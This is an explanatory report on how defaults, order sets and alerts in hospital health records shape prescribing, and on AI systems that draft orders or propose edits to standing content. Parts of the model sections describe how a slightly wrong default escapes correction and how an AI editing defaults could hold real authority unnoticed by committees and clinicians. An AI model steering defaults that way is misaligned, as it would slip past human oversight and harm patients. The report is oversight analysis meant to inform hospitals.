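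DellaVigna and Linos compared nudges in academic journals with trials by two government nudge units. The average gain was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 in the government trials, according to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*. The comparison left out defaults, so it provides little direct evidence about them, but it does show how far a published average can be from what an organization should expect.

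Nudges in general seem to have a weak effect in health. A 2026 review, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, cites a synthesis that put the average effect there at 0.17, with a margin of error that included zero. The review suggests that the effect is small because health nudges are often aimed at difficult things people have to do repeatedly, such as exercising or taking medicine. If that is right, the low figure has little bearing on an order form, where the clinician makes a choice once and other people carry it out.

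Defaults probably influence choices more than most nudges do, but no single estimate of how much more is reliable. For a hospital, the trials of defaults in health records are a better guide than any average that includes canteens and pension plans.

### How far a default can move before anyone corrects it

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much room saved effort gives to whoever sets a default. Suppose the number of tablets a prescriber would ideally choose is *x*, and the default is *d*. Keeping a wrong default has a cost of *k*(*d* − *x*)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad, and *k* stands for how much errors matter. Changing the default has a cost of *c*, which includes the attention it takes as well as the typing. The prescriber changes the default only if

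*k*(*d* − *x*)² > *c*.

A prescriber therefore keeps any default within √(*c*/*k*) of their ideal. If *k* is 1 and *c* is 9, that distance is three tablets, so a prescriber who wants 12 will accept any default from 9 to 15. If all prescribers want 12 and the default starts there, none of them will correct a shift of up to three tablets in either direction.

This prescriber would give out the most tablets if the default were 15. If it were 20, the prescriber would make the effort to type 12 instead. In this model, the most influential default is only moderately wrong, which also makes it harder for overseers to spot.

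A default's influence also depends on whether prescribers agree with each other. In a hypothetical group of nine, the prescribers want 8, 9, 10 and so on up to 16 tablets, and each accepts any default within three tablets of what they want. With a default of 12, everyone who wants between 9 and 15 signs for 12, and the nine prescriptions add up to 108 tablets. If the default rises to 13, six prescribers sign for one tablet more. But the one who wants 9 now types 9, and the one who wants 16 accepts 13, so the total is still 108. If all nine had wanted 12, the same change would have added nine tablets.

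This may be why the default of 10 tablets in the Penn emergency departments did not change the average. A hospital that tracks only the average would miss how many patients get a different number of tablets.

The model leaves out endorsement, in which people take the default as advice and change their ideal. Suppose a resident who would have chosen 12 tablets moves halfway toward the default. If the default is 18, the resident's new ideal is 15. The default now seems only three tablets too high, so the resident keeps it. Endorsement here doubles the range of defaults that go uncorrected, from three tablets either side of 12 to six.

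Endorsement also means that a default can influence people who change it. With a default of 20, the same resident would come to see 16 as ideal and type that. If defaults worked only by saving effort, the resident would type 12, as before. A hospital could test for this by checking its records to see whether clinicians who override a new default go back to their old number or choose one between the two.

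The model assumes that prescribers always compare the default with what they would ideally prescribe, but the Michigan surgeons often seem not to have done so.

### Making the only offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, 1978) describes a model from political economy in which the person who makes an offer has even more power. This person, the agenda setter, makes a single proposal. The other side can accept or reject it but cannot amend it, and the status quo continues if the proposal is rejected.

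Suppose the proposal is a level of spending. The status quo is 0, the decider wants 4 and the proposer wants 10. The status quo is 4 away from the decider's ideal, so the decider will accept anything up to 8, which is equally far away. The proposer offers 8 and it passes, leaving the decider no better off than before despite having a full veto. (At exactly 8 the decider has no preference either way, so a careful proposer might offer slightly less.)

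The proposer gets this power from the poor alternative. If the status quo had been 3, the decider would have rejected anything above 5.

An ordinary default does not fit this model well, because a prescriber who dislikes 8 can type 4. If changing the number took no effort and the prescriber already knew what they wanted, the default would have no influence. If changing it takes as much effort as in the tablet example, the highest default this prescriber would keep is 7.

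The model fits better when amending is hard. A doctor who dislikes part of a long order set may have to either accept all of it or enter each order by hand. Entering them by hand is slow, so the doctor may accept orders they would never have picked individually. A hospital committee that can only approve or reject an AI system's finished edit is in a similar position. If the current order set is badly out of date, the committee may approve an edit that is much worse than one it would have written itself.

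Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the decider knows what they want. That is plausible for a voter with a firm view on a school budget, but less so for a medical resident wondering how many tablets people usually need after a tonsillectomy.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A manager with formal authority may not have had time to study the options. If a well-informed subordinate recommends one, and the two have similar enough interests, the manager will usually approve it because choosing blindly could be much worse.

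In their model, the manager has probability *E* of learning enough to choose independently, and the subordinate has probability *e*. The subordinate's recommendation decides the outcome when only the subordinate is informed, which has probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the manager is informed about 30% of decisions and the subordinate about 90%, the subordinate in effect makes 63% of them. When managers become busier, they study fewer decisions, and their subordinates gain real authority without any change in the rules.

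This describes the Michigan surgeons quite well. They kept the formal authority to prescribe any number of doses, but when a surgeon signed for 12 without thinking about it, the team that had edited the order set held the real authority over that number. An AI system that edits defaults could gain real authority in the same way. Even if the hospital requires a committee to approve each edit and a clinician to sign each order, the AI system could still be effectively in control if neither studies the number.

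Unlike Aghion and Tirole's subordinate, who knows about the decision at hand, whoever sets a default never sees the patient. The Michigan researchers knew better than any one surgeon how many doses patients typically took, but they knew nothing about the particular teenager going home that afternoon. For a typical patient, the default may well be better than the surgeon's own guess, especially if the surgeon learned to prescribe when 50 doses was normal, so accepting it is not always an abdication.

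The manager in Aghion and Tirole's model also knows that they are following a recommendation and who made it, but in Michigan nobody who relied on the recommendation knew that it had changed.

### The arithmetic of reach

A default's influence on one form may be modest, but the same default appears on every form. Its total effect is roughly

uses per month × change in uptake × months in force.

If clinicians use an order form 1,000 times a month, an edit that raises the uptake of one test by 52 percentage points adds 520 orders a month, or 6,240 a year. Preselecting the platelet count at Hershey raised its uptake by about that much. Even a small change, such as cutting two tablets from the average prescription on a form used just as often, means patients take home 24,000 fewer tablets a year.

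*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) found an average effect of only 0.063 after correcting for publication bias, but noted that a policy's small effects can matter a great deal when they reach many people for a long time.

The calculation counts orders, not benefits or harms to patients, and assumes that the change in uptake stays constant while the edit is in force. Its accuracy also depends on the estimate of uptake, which varies widely between forms.

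An AI system that advises on one case at a time could also add 520 orders a month, but it would have to advise on about 1,000 cases and be as persuasive as the default. The clinician could weigh each piece of advice against what they knew of the patient. If the hospital switched the adviser off, its influence on new orders would stop that day. But an edit to a default continues to influence orders after the pharmacist who made it has retired, or after the hospital has replaced the AI model that made it.

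Advice and defaults also fail differently. Suppose an AI adviser gives bad advice in 2% of cases, and its mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases it will make about 20 mistakes, and nearly always between 11 and 29. Now suppose an AI system instead edits a default used on 1,000 forms, with a 2% chance that the edit is bad. The expected number of bad forms is still 20, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

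The errors from one edit are correlated because they have the same cause. If *n* is the number of cases, *p* the chance of an error in each and *ρ* the correlation between errors, the variance of the total number of errors is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 4 errors with no correlation, but 140 with perfect correlation, as when every form has the same default.

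Real advice falls somewhere in between. A single AI model will tend to make the same mistake with similar patients, and a correlation of just 0.05 would raise the standard deviation to about 32. Case-by-case advice from one model is therefore riskier than it appears in the simple comparison, but unlike a fixed default, it can vary with the patient. The hospital can, however, correct a bad default for all future patients with one more edit.

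### When a default has less influence

Jachimowicz and colleagues expect defaults to have less influence on people with firm views, but they could not test this because too few studies measured how strongly people felt beforehand. Some of the Michigan surgeons thought it would be difficult to introduce a default where senior surgeons had fixed ideas about the right number of doses. Their colleagues might doubt that 12 doses were enough, since many had learned that patients needed 50 or more.

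High stakes should also weaken a default, at least when the clinician has them in mind. In the effort model, higher stakes mean a larger *k*. If errors matter nine times as much, clinicians leave a default uncorrected only when it is within one tablet of the ideal, instead of within three. But someone who cares about a decision and doesn't know what to do will put in more effort, and may then take the default as the best advice available. This could help explain why palliative care defaults had such large effects despite the stakes.

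The surgeons also expected defaults to be less useful for operations after which some patients have much more pain than others. When a default is far from what a patient needs, changing it is worth the trouble, but the clinician has to notice the mismatch. Preselecting the NSAID in San Francisco raised orders for it about as much for patients with a recorded reason to avoid it as for everyone else.

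## Which defaults, templates and checklists do AI systems already write?

AI systems in commercial health records already draft orders for individual patients, and clinicians review and sign the drafts. Researchers have also used AI systems to propose changes to standing content such as order sets, and at least one proposal became a formal request to change an order set. An AI system could in principle edit a hospital's order sets without prior approval, but nobody seems to have documented a hospital that allows this.

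### Orders drafted for one patient

In February 2026 the electronic health record company Oracle added order drafting to its AI assistant for doctors. According to Oracle (2026), the software listens to the appointment and drafts orders for tests, scans, prescriptions and follow-up visits, which the doctor reviews and approves. It fills in the details from earlier orders, the doctor's "ordering favorites" and the organization's ordering preferences.

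Favorites and organizational preferences are standing content, or close to it. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "I'll send you home with something for the pain," without naming a drug or a number of tablets. The software has to leave those fields blank or find the details elsewhere. Pennic (2026), in *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features*, reports that the software uses favorites and preferences to propose a dosage or a test. A default that a hospital chose years ago could therefore appear in a draft that looks tailored to the patient. The default could also reinforce itself if doctors sign the drafts and the software consults those signed orders when writing new ones. Oracle's announcement doesn't explain how much weight each source gets, so the strength of this effect is hard to judge.

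Epic released a similar tool, AI Charting, in the same week. It drafts the note during the visit and queues up orders based on the conversation, according to Epic. The company told MedTech Dive that clinicians must review the suggested orders before placing them, and that Epic and its customers track how many changes clinicians make to the drafts. (Few changes could mean that the drafts are good or that clinicians aren't reading them closely.)

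AI Charting, which hospitals already use, can also make small changes to a template. If a clinician asks it to format part of a note as a bulleted list, it will apply the new structure to future notes as well. The stakes are low, since the clinician asked for the change and it concerns their own notes.

Standing content can also determine what an AI system looks at before it writes a draft. In November 2025, Stanford began piloting an assistant for electronic consultations, in which one doctor sends a written question to a specialist. According to AMIA's *System Demonstrations 1* (2026), a medical informatics conference program, the assistant sorts the question into a category, such as a particular condition. It then retrieves the parts of the patient's chart specified in advance for that category and drafts a reply. If the specification omits a relevant test result, the draft will probably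 omit it too.

### Suggestions for alerts and order sets

Vanderbilt University Medical Center maintains 1,496 order sets, and checking them all against current evidence takes experts a lot of time. Its researchers have tried using AI to find changes worth making, starting with alerts.

Liu, Wright and colleagues gave ChatGPT the logic of seven clinical alerts from Vanderbilt and asked, among other things, which patients the alerts should exclude (*Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, 2023). ChatGPT produced 36 suggestions. Five experts rated these alongside 29 from Vanderbilt staff without being told which were which, but ChatGPT's were more than twice as long on average and may have been easy to recognize.

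Nine of the 20 best-rated suggestions came from ChatGPT, but on average the experts rated its suggestions lower than those from staff. On a five-point scale, they gave ChatGPT's suggestions 2.7 for usefulness and the staff's 3.5. For whether they could accept a suggestion without edits, they gave ChatGPT 1.8 and the staff 2.8.

One of ChatGPT's better suggestions was to add three drugs to a list of medicines that suppress the immune system. One of the three, "etanerfigut", does not exist and was probably an error for etanercept. The experts rated the suggestion 4.4 for usefulness but only 2.2 for acceptance without edits. Those ratings seem about right, because the idea was good but an alert using that list would have missed patients taking etanercept.

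In *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) moved on to order sets with a more elaborate system, which they built in 2024 on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It has five agents, each with its own instructions, and a manager that selects which agent runs next. One agent reads the order set and looks for missing, outdated or inappropriate items. Another searches for articles and guidelines, and a third retrieves the five most relevant documents from a library. A fourth checks each drug's class and whether it is still on the market, and the fifth writes the list of suggestions.

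The team altered 45 order sets, removing one correct drug from each and adding an unrelated one. The system suggested restoring the missing drug in 41 of the sets and removing the unrelated one in 38. These scores probably overstate how well the system works, because the team used the same 45 sets to adjust the agents' instructions. An unrelated drug is also easier to spot than a plausible mistake, such as a default quantity that is slightly too high.

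The team then ran the system on 71 unaltered order sets, and it made 735 suggestions. Three physicians rated the 96 suggestions for the nine most used sets. They scored 54% as highly accurate, but 19% as highly useful, 16% as highly feasible and 12% as likely to have a direct impact. They found no invented facts, though 11% of the suggestions were redundant. One physician reviewed the 639 suggestions for the other 62 sets and judged 122 (19%) useful, with at least one useful suggestion for 52 of the sets.

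The physicians often disagreed. In 44 cases, one gave a score of 4 where another gave a 2. Their ratings suggest they were not generous, even though all three were also authors of the study.

A suggestion can be medically correct but useless to a particular hospital. The system proposed adding a panel of baseline laboratory tests to the orders for behavioral health admissions, and reviewers couldn't tell whether that fit how the staff there worked. The system's library may be part of the reason. Almost 99% of its roughly 51.6 million words came from StatPearls, a general medical reference, and about 0.2% came from Vanderbilt's handbook for its own residents. The agents search by relevance, so these shares don't directly measure influence, but the system had little information about local practice. The nine most heavily used order sets may also have had less room for improvement, because frequently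 used sets have often been manually revised several times.

Five of the six example suggestions printed in the study add something, such as a carotid ultrasound for some patients in the neurology admission orders or acetaminophen in the orders for chronic low back pain. None of the six changes which items are preselected, so these edits would probably affect orders less than a new default would. But a system that mainly adds items will make order sets longer, and clinicians will have more to read each time.

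The system's suggestion that went furthest was to add apixaban, a blood thinner, as an alternative in the order set for patients recovering from a knee replacement. Ordering data supported the idea, since doctors using that order set often ordered apixaban separately. The team submitted a request to change the order set, but Liu and colleagues do not report whether the hospital made the change. At every step after the system made the suggestion, a person decided whether to pursue it.

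### Teaching a filter what experts like

Only about one suggestion in five was useful, so the Vanderbilt team tried to have a model discard the rest. They asked a separate copy of GPT-4o to score each suggestion's usefulness. At first, its agreement with the physician's judgments was only 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the team showed it the 96 suggestions that physicians had already rated, agreement rose to 0.41, which is usually called moderate.

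The resulting filter kept 453 of the 639 suggestions, including 92% of the useful ones. It raised the useful share modestly, from 19% to about 25%, but removed roughly ten useful suggestions. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's own judgment of usefulness isn't enough.

The filter also changes who has influence over the order sets. The physician who judged all 639 suggestions was one of the three whose ratings had served as examples, so the filter largely learned to predict one person's preferences. If a hospital used it routinely, a committee would never see suggestions that this physician would probably have disliked.

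The system cost between $0.29 and $0.58 per order set, so Vanderbilt could run it on all 1,496 for less than $900. At the rate in the study, that would produce about 15,000 suggestions, and having experts read them would cost far more than generating them.

Current models are far stronger than GPT-4o and would probably catch more errors and make fewer weak suggestions. They would still need information about how a hospital works, because the main complaint was poor fit with the hospital rather than bad medicine. Liu was still presenting the order-set system in April 2026, in a talk that also covered the difficulty of moving such research from experiments into clinics (Stony Brook Medicine, *LLMs for Clinical Decision Support and Patient Messaging*, 2026).

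A second group of systems has reached the pilot stage. At AMIA's May 2026 conference, Phrase Health and BSW Health presented a system that links outside evidence to a hospital's order sets and lists the differences. The conference program describes early deployments at two health systems, meant to show people which order sets to review. It reports that the approach is feasible but doesn't give figures on how many of the listed differences were real problems.

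### Templates and rules written from scratch

Writing a new template is harder than suggesting a change to an old one, because the writer has to decide what to leave out. *Asking the Right Questions* (McCoy, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on this task using Stanford's templates for electronic consultations, which list the information a primary care doctor should send to the specialist. The researchers refined their prompts on 20 of the templates. For 125 others, they gave six models only the specialty and the condition, then compared the models' templates with the ones Stanford's experts had written.

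| Model | Share of the experts' items covered | Items per item in the experts' template |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.2% | 2.58 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82.0% | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 1.56 |
| Kimi K2 | 78.2% | 1.50 |
| GPT-4o | 76.0% | 1.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.2% | 1.27 |

Models with higher coverage achieved it partly by writing more. When the researchers kept only the items ranked most important, up to the length of the experts' template, o3's coverage fell to 60.4%, below Kimi K2's 69.5%. A copy of o3 did the grading, but physicians who checked a sample fully agreed with 94% of the matches it found. Coverage also varied by specialty, from 97% in nephrology to about 61% in psychiatry.

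In a second test, o3 wrote templates for 20 new topics, and physicians judged 361 of the 494 items necessary, or about 18 per template. Stanford's existing templates contain eight items on average. The topics were different, so the comparison is rough, but the gap within neurology was about as wide, at 23.6 items against 11.6.

This suggests that people who review a long AI draft approve more than they would have written themselves. Each item may look reasonable on its own, and the reviewer doesn't have to fill in the form for every referred patient, as the primary care doctor does. An organization that wants short templates might do better to ask its reviewers for the eight most important items than to ask whether each item is acceptable.

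Models have also written complete sets of rules. In Australia, emergency, trauma and infectious disease clinicians built a program that sorted COVID-19 patients into risk levels from the symptoms and vital signs they sent in. The default rating was amber, and rules could change it to red, green or uncertain. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, asked eight models to write rules for the same job. When the instructions did not list the variables to use, the models instead wrote rules for screening people for COVID-19.

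When the variables were listed, the best combination of model and instructions agreed with the clinicians' rules on about 82% of 3,277 ratings, and the worst on about 32%. Even the best differed on around 600 ratings. Some of those differences could be improvements, since the study measured agreement with the clinicians' rules, not whether patients got the right care. Sivasothy and colleagues see AI-written rules as a first draft for clinicians to refine.

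Two projects give the model a narrower job. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), a model proposes items for scores and checklists in which every item counts equally. A statistical procedure then accepts or rejects each item using patient data set aside for testing. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), AI coding assistants draft rules that work out a cancer's stage and match the patient to a scenario in a treatment guideline. The researchers use tests to guide revisions and review the code themselves before evaluating it. Testing against patient data works well for a score that predicts something measurable, but it helps less in deciding which questions belong in a consultation template.

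### Could an agent reconfigure the record system?

Electronic health records (EHRs) are laborious to configure, which gives hospitals a reason to hand the work to AI. Oracle's EHR has up to 850 tools for changing its content and settings, according to *The Elastic Electronic Health Record* (Uptegraft, Black and colleagues, 2025). Building a simple form can involve a dozen of them and take a skilled person a week.

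Uptegraft and colleagues propose an electronic health record system that would suggest changes to its own configuration and make them once a person approved. In one example, the AI monitors how clinicians treat the common cold and finds those who finish their orders fastest using personal order sets. It merges those order sets into one for all primary care physicians and queues it for approval. In another example, a US screening guideline lowers the starting age for mammograms, and the AI proposes matching changes to orders, forms and templates.

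In their proposal, Uptegraft and colleagues call the first kind of edit optimizing choice architecture, by which they mainly mean reducing the clicks and keystrokes needed to reach a good outcome. But the fastest way to treat a cold isn't necessarily the best, and an order set built from the habits of quick prescribers could spread those habits to everyone. The researchers would check for this by tracking clinical outcomes as well as speed.

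They would also require a person to approve every change to clinical content. The AI would act without prior approval only on the underlying database, for example by adjusting how much memory the database uses, and would log those changes for people to review later. Nobody had built or tested such a system when they wrote.

Among the new products, Epic's Agent Factory, which lets hospitals build AI agents without writing code, comes closest to writing defaults. Its first agents at Advocate Health and ECU Health don't edit defaults or order sets, however. At Advocate Health, they summarize charts for pharmacists who verify medication orders, and help with infusion scheduling and messages to patients. At ECU Health in North Carolina, they summarize records for nurses handling transfers and for staff planning discharges, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early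 AI Agent Deployments* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that early adopters are using Agent Factory and that Epic will make it widely available in 2027.

However, the instructions that hospitals give such agents work much like standing content. ECU Health's staff found the discharge summaries too long, so the hospital revised the agent's prompt, which changed the summaries for every later patient. A hospital that carefully reviews edits to its note templates could easily overlook a prompt edit, although both affect what clinicians read before they decide.

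Whether an agent can change an order set depends on which functions it can use. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated health record, gives them tools to read a patient's chart and create orders, referrals, appointments and messages, but none to change a default. Epic is opening its software to outside agents. According to *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026), an executive said in November that these agents could connect in 2027 but didn't specify which functions they could use.

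At the same event, Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health pointed out that software can sometimes reach more of the system by operating the screens as a person would than by using official connections. An agent working this way with the login of someone who builds order sets could presumably do whatever that person is allowed to do.

Hospitals already limit what people may change in their electronic health record (EHR) systems. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, doctors with permission to configure the EHR are called physician builders, and those in the first tier cannot change workflow rules or the settings that define user roles. When a medical student builds something, a physician builder must recreate it by hand. A hospital could apply similar limits to an AI agent.

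### How widely hospitals use these tools

Usage figures vary widely depending on what they count. More than 85% of Epic's customers use at least some of its AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026), but this includes tools for billing and summarizing charts, which don't write orders. McHugh and Higley (2026), in *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI*, report that 3% of health systems have deployed AI agents. They work for a consultancy, and the figure is best treated as rough.

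Order drafting falls in between. Seven organizations had AI Charting when Epic released it, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*, and by August clinicians in more than 70 specialties were using Epic's charting tool. Oracle's customers may be further behind. In April 2026, two months after the launch, Southwest General, a hospital that had produced about 81,800 notes with Oracle's assistant, was still only planning to add order drafting, according to Oracle. Neither company's launch announcement gives the number of orders that begin as AI drafts.

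Some hospitals are deliberately adopting AI features slowly. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, has held back 50 of Epic's AI features and plans to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*). Adam Farren, who runs Canvas Medical, a rival EHR company, told MedCity News (2026) that hospitals weren't ready for Agent Factory and should first prove themselves with agents that do one narrow job. Farren has a commercial reason to say this, but the early Agent Factory projects take much the same approach.

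## Why do faulty or slanted defaults go unnoticed?

AI systems have edited too little standing content, such as defaults and alerts, to have much of a track record, so the cases in this section all involve content that people made without AI. Many concern alerts, because hospital software can log each alert that appears, which lets researchers estimate how many are missing. A wrong default gives no comparable sign, because the form still opens and fills in a number as usual.

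### The alert that faded

In February 2013, Adam Wright, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, was demonstrating the hospital's electronic health record system for a study comparing such systems. He chose to show an alert about amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. The alert was supposed to suggest a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for a year and had not had the test in the past year. Wright opened the records of several test patients who met these conditions, and no alert appeared.

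Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the fault to November 2009, when the EHR's internal number for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the alert, which still applied only to patients whose records contained the old number.

Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old number, so their alerts continued. New patients got the new number, but their alerts weren't due until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts slowly declined as patients with the old number stopped taking the drug and others started. The hospital fixed the alert the day after the demonstration, more than three years after the number changed. Wright and colleagues estimate that 9,774 of about 33,000 expected alerts never appeared. Fewer patients than that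 were affected, because the same alert can appear many times for one person.

Nobody had edited the alert itself. A committee that carefully reviewed every edit to the hospital's alerts would have had nothing to review.

### The rule that someone edited by mistake

The discovery prompted the team to graph how often each of the system's 201 active alerts had appeared over the years. Massachusetts requires regular lead tests for children, but one graph showed that the reminder to test two-year-olds had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and then resumed in 2011. The reminders for children aged one, three and four had continued normally.

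The team had trouble finding out why. Staff were supposed to record every rule edit in a separate database, but the database listed no edits to this rule since 2006. The team then found a little-known automatic log of edits in the EHR's source code. Its entries suggested that someone had changed the rule several times around when the failure began, but a bug made it impossible to reconstruct what had changed when. Finally, the team had old backup tapes restored, from a month before the failure began and a month after.

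The tapes showed that someone had added two conditions to the rule, one about the patient's gender and one about smoking. Neither specified which patients to match, and the software treated an empty condition as false, so the rule never applied to any child. Someone later removed both conditions, again without recording it. Over 850 days, about 177,000 reminders failed to appear.

Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer meant to edit a different rule and opened this one by mistake. If so, the engineer would have tested only the intended rule. The hospital had no routine for checking that the other rules still worked after an edit.

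Two other failures at the Brigham produced too many alerts, and users complained almost immediately. After a software upgrade, the system suggested a mammogram and a Pap smear for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other case, an external service that classified drugs stopped recognizing aspirin and similar medicines, so doctors got alerts to start these drugs in heart patients who were already taking them.

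| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Drug's number changed elsewhere in the system | 9,774 alerts missing | More than three years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two empty conditions | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | Graphs of past alerts |
| Reminders of all kinds | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Users complained |
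| Aspirin or similar drug for heart patients | External service failed | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users complained |

In four cases at one hospital, the failures that annoyed people lasted days or weeks, while the silent ones lasted years. That is a small sample, but failures elsewhere follow much the same pattern.

### How common such failures are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians who oversee clinical software at their organizations. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen CDS malfunction at their organization, 19 of them at least once a year. Organizations usually found malfunctions through user reports, which 24 respondents mentioned. None was totally confident that their organization could catch every malfunction before it reached users.

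The respondents came from a professional mailing list, and people who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to answer, so 27 out of 29 can't be taken as a national rate. But respondents could only count the malfunctions they knew about. At the Brigham, users often knew of a malfunction when the people responsible for safety and software did not.

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2017) classified a larger collection of 68 cases from 14 US organizations in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. In 14 cases, someone designed a rule correctly but built it wrongly, for instance by typing 10 instead of 16 as the minimum age for a screening test. In 11, the design was wrong. Ten began when a new drug or code entered the system and nobody updated the rule, as with amiodarone, and another ten came from defects in the EHR software. Most of the rest involved moving rules between test and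 live systems, changes in how the system recorded values, or failures of outside services.

More than half of the rules (37) had never worked properly. A graph of past alerts can show a sudden drop, but not that a rule was wrong from its first day.

Alerts that appeared when they shouldn't have outnumbered alerts that failed to appear, 33 to 18. This may reflect what people notice more than what goes wrong, since users discovered 37 of the 68 malfunctions. At one organization, an employee had to switch on a flu vaccination reminder each year. In two separate years that employee was on leave, and nobody switched it on. At another hospital, a tool that advised on imaging orders stopped issuing alerts for four days, and nobody complained. Automated monitoring caught the failure after daily alerts fell from over 1,000 to zero.

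A rule can also fail because the world changes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who weren't already taking a drug to help them quit. The alert relied on a list of such drugs, which included anything containing varenicline. In 2021 a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came on the market, and the software automatically added it to the list. Smokers who used the spray then stopped triggering the alert. One of the researchers happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and thought to check the list.

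When another alert wrongly asked doctors to monitor patients using cyclosporine eye drops, doctors typed comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" They left no such comments about the smoking alert because it wasn't appearing on their screens.

### Defaults that clinicians left in place

Analysts at the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency, verified 324 reports of errors or unsafe conditions involving defaults in electronic health record software. The time for a drug or test was wrong in 200 reports, the dose was wrong in 71, and orders stopped automatically when they shouldn't have in 28. The analysts could identify the source of the wrong information in 168 reports. In 128 of these, someone had left a default unchanged, and in 19 the software had overwritten what a user had entered.

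Only four of the 324 error reports described harm to a patient, all of it temporary. In 314 the patient was unharmed, and the other six described unsafe conditions. One of the four harmed patients received too much muscle relaxant because someone accepted the default dose, and another received an extra dose of morphine because the default time came too soon after the last dose. A third developed a fever after a default stop time canceled an antibiotic. The fourth patient's sodium levels kept rising because nobody was giving a drug that a default note assigned to respiratory therapists. The therapists weren't giving it, and the nurses relied on the note.

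These figures are reassuring about the errors people reported, but they include only errors that people could recognize. The analysts found the cases by searching reports from 2004 to 2013 for the word "default", according to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*. For a case to be found, someone had to notice an error, connect it to a default, and use that word. This is easiest when the default differs from what the clinician meant to order.

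Only nine reports concerned a default that no longer matched current practice. This doesn't show that outdated defaults are rare, because a doctor who accepts an outdated dose believing it is right gets the dose they intended and has no error to report.

*Electronic Health Record Transitions* (Bates and Ratwani, 2023) describes a worse kind of error, made when one institution switched to a new EHR. Someone accidentally set the default frequency of an important opioid too high across the whole institution. Clinicians should know how often to give the drug, but Bates and Ratwani observe that they usually assume a suggested dose is right for the patient, as the Michigan surgeons did when they trusted their order set. Because the setting applied to everybody, one patient's order would not have looked unusual beside another's. The paper doesn't report how long the error lasted or whether it harmed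 anyone.

Even an obvious error can last. The new system had the wrong practice location for either Bates or Ratwani, who had to correct it by hand for every patient before the bill could go out. The organization took nine months to fix it.

### An alert that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave its EHR to doctors for free and earned money partly by selling alerts to drug companies. About 30,000 medical practices used the software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion agreed was true, gives the most detailed account of one such sale. It calls the customer only "Pharma Co. X", but prosecutors later identified it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

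Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in 2013. One early idea was to help doctors check whether patients had a history of substance abuse before starting them on long-term opioids. They dropped it in favor of an alert intended to sell more of Purdue's extended-release opioids, which carry greater risks of overdose than short-acting ones. Practice Fusion estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

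Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for a study of past data. The contract, which took effect in March 2016, included a promise that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products.

Purdue's marketers helped design the alert. One of them asked for a box where doctors could record that they had started an extended-release opioid, hoping it would prompt them to reconsider the patient's treatment. A Practice Fusion salesperson sent back a draft that listed extended-release opioids among the treatment options, and Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change. This approval was a form of change review, but the officer worked for the company selling the alert and, like the salesperson, had no experience treating pain.

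Two weeks after the contract took effect, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published guidelines on opioids for chronic pain. The guidelines advised doctors to prefer other treatments and, if they used an opioid, to start with a short-acting one. People working on the alert at both companies read the guidelines and left these recommendations out of the alert.

The alert went live in July 2016. It prompted doctors to record a pain score, then to ask some patients a longer set of questions about their pain, and finally to choose a treatment plan from an alphabetical menu of nine options. The sixth option was "Opioid therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)", which came after physical therapy and other non-drug treatments and just before "Pain resolved".

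The menu had no preselected option and no brand names. A doctor glancing at it would have seen an ordinary list of ways to manage pain. The problem was mostly what the companies left out. The alert did not mention that extended-release opioids were for severe pain that other treatments could not control, and it offered the same menu for patients with milder pain. It also did not check for the risk of addiction.

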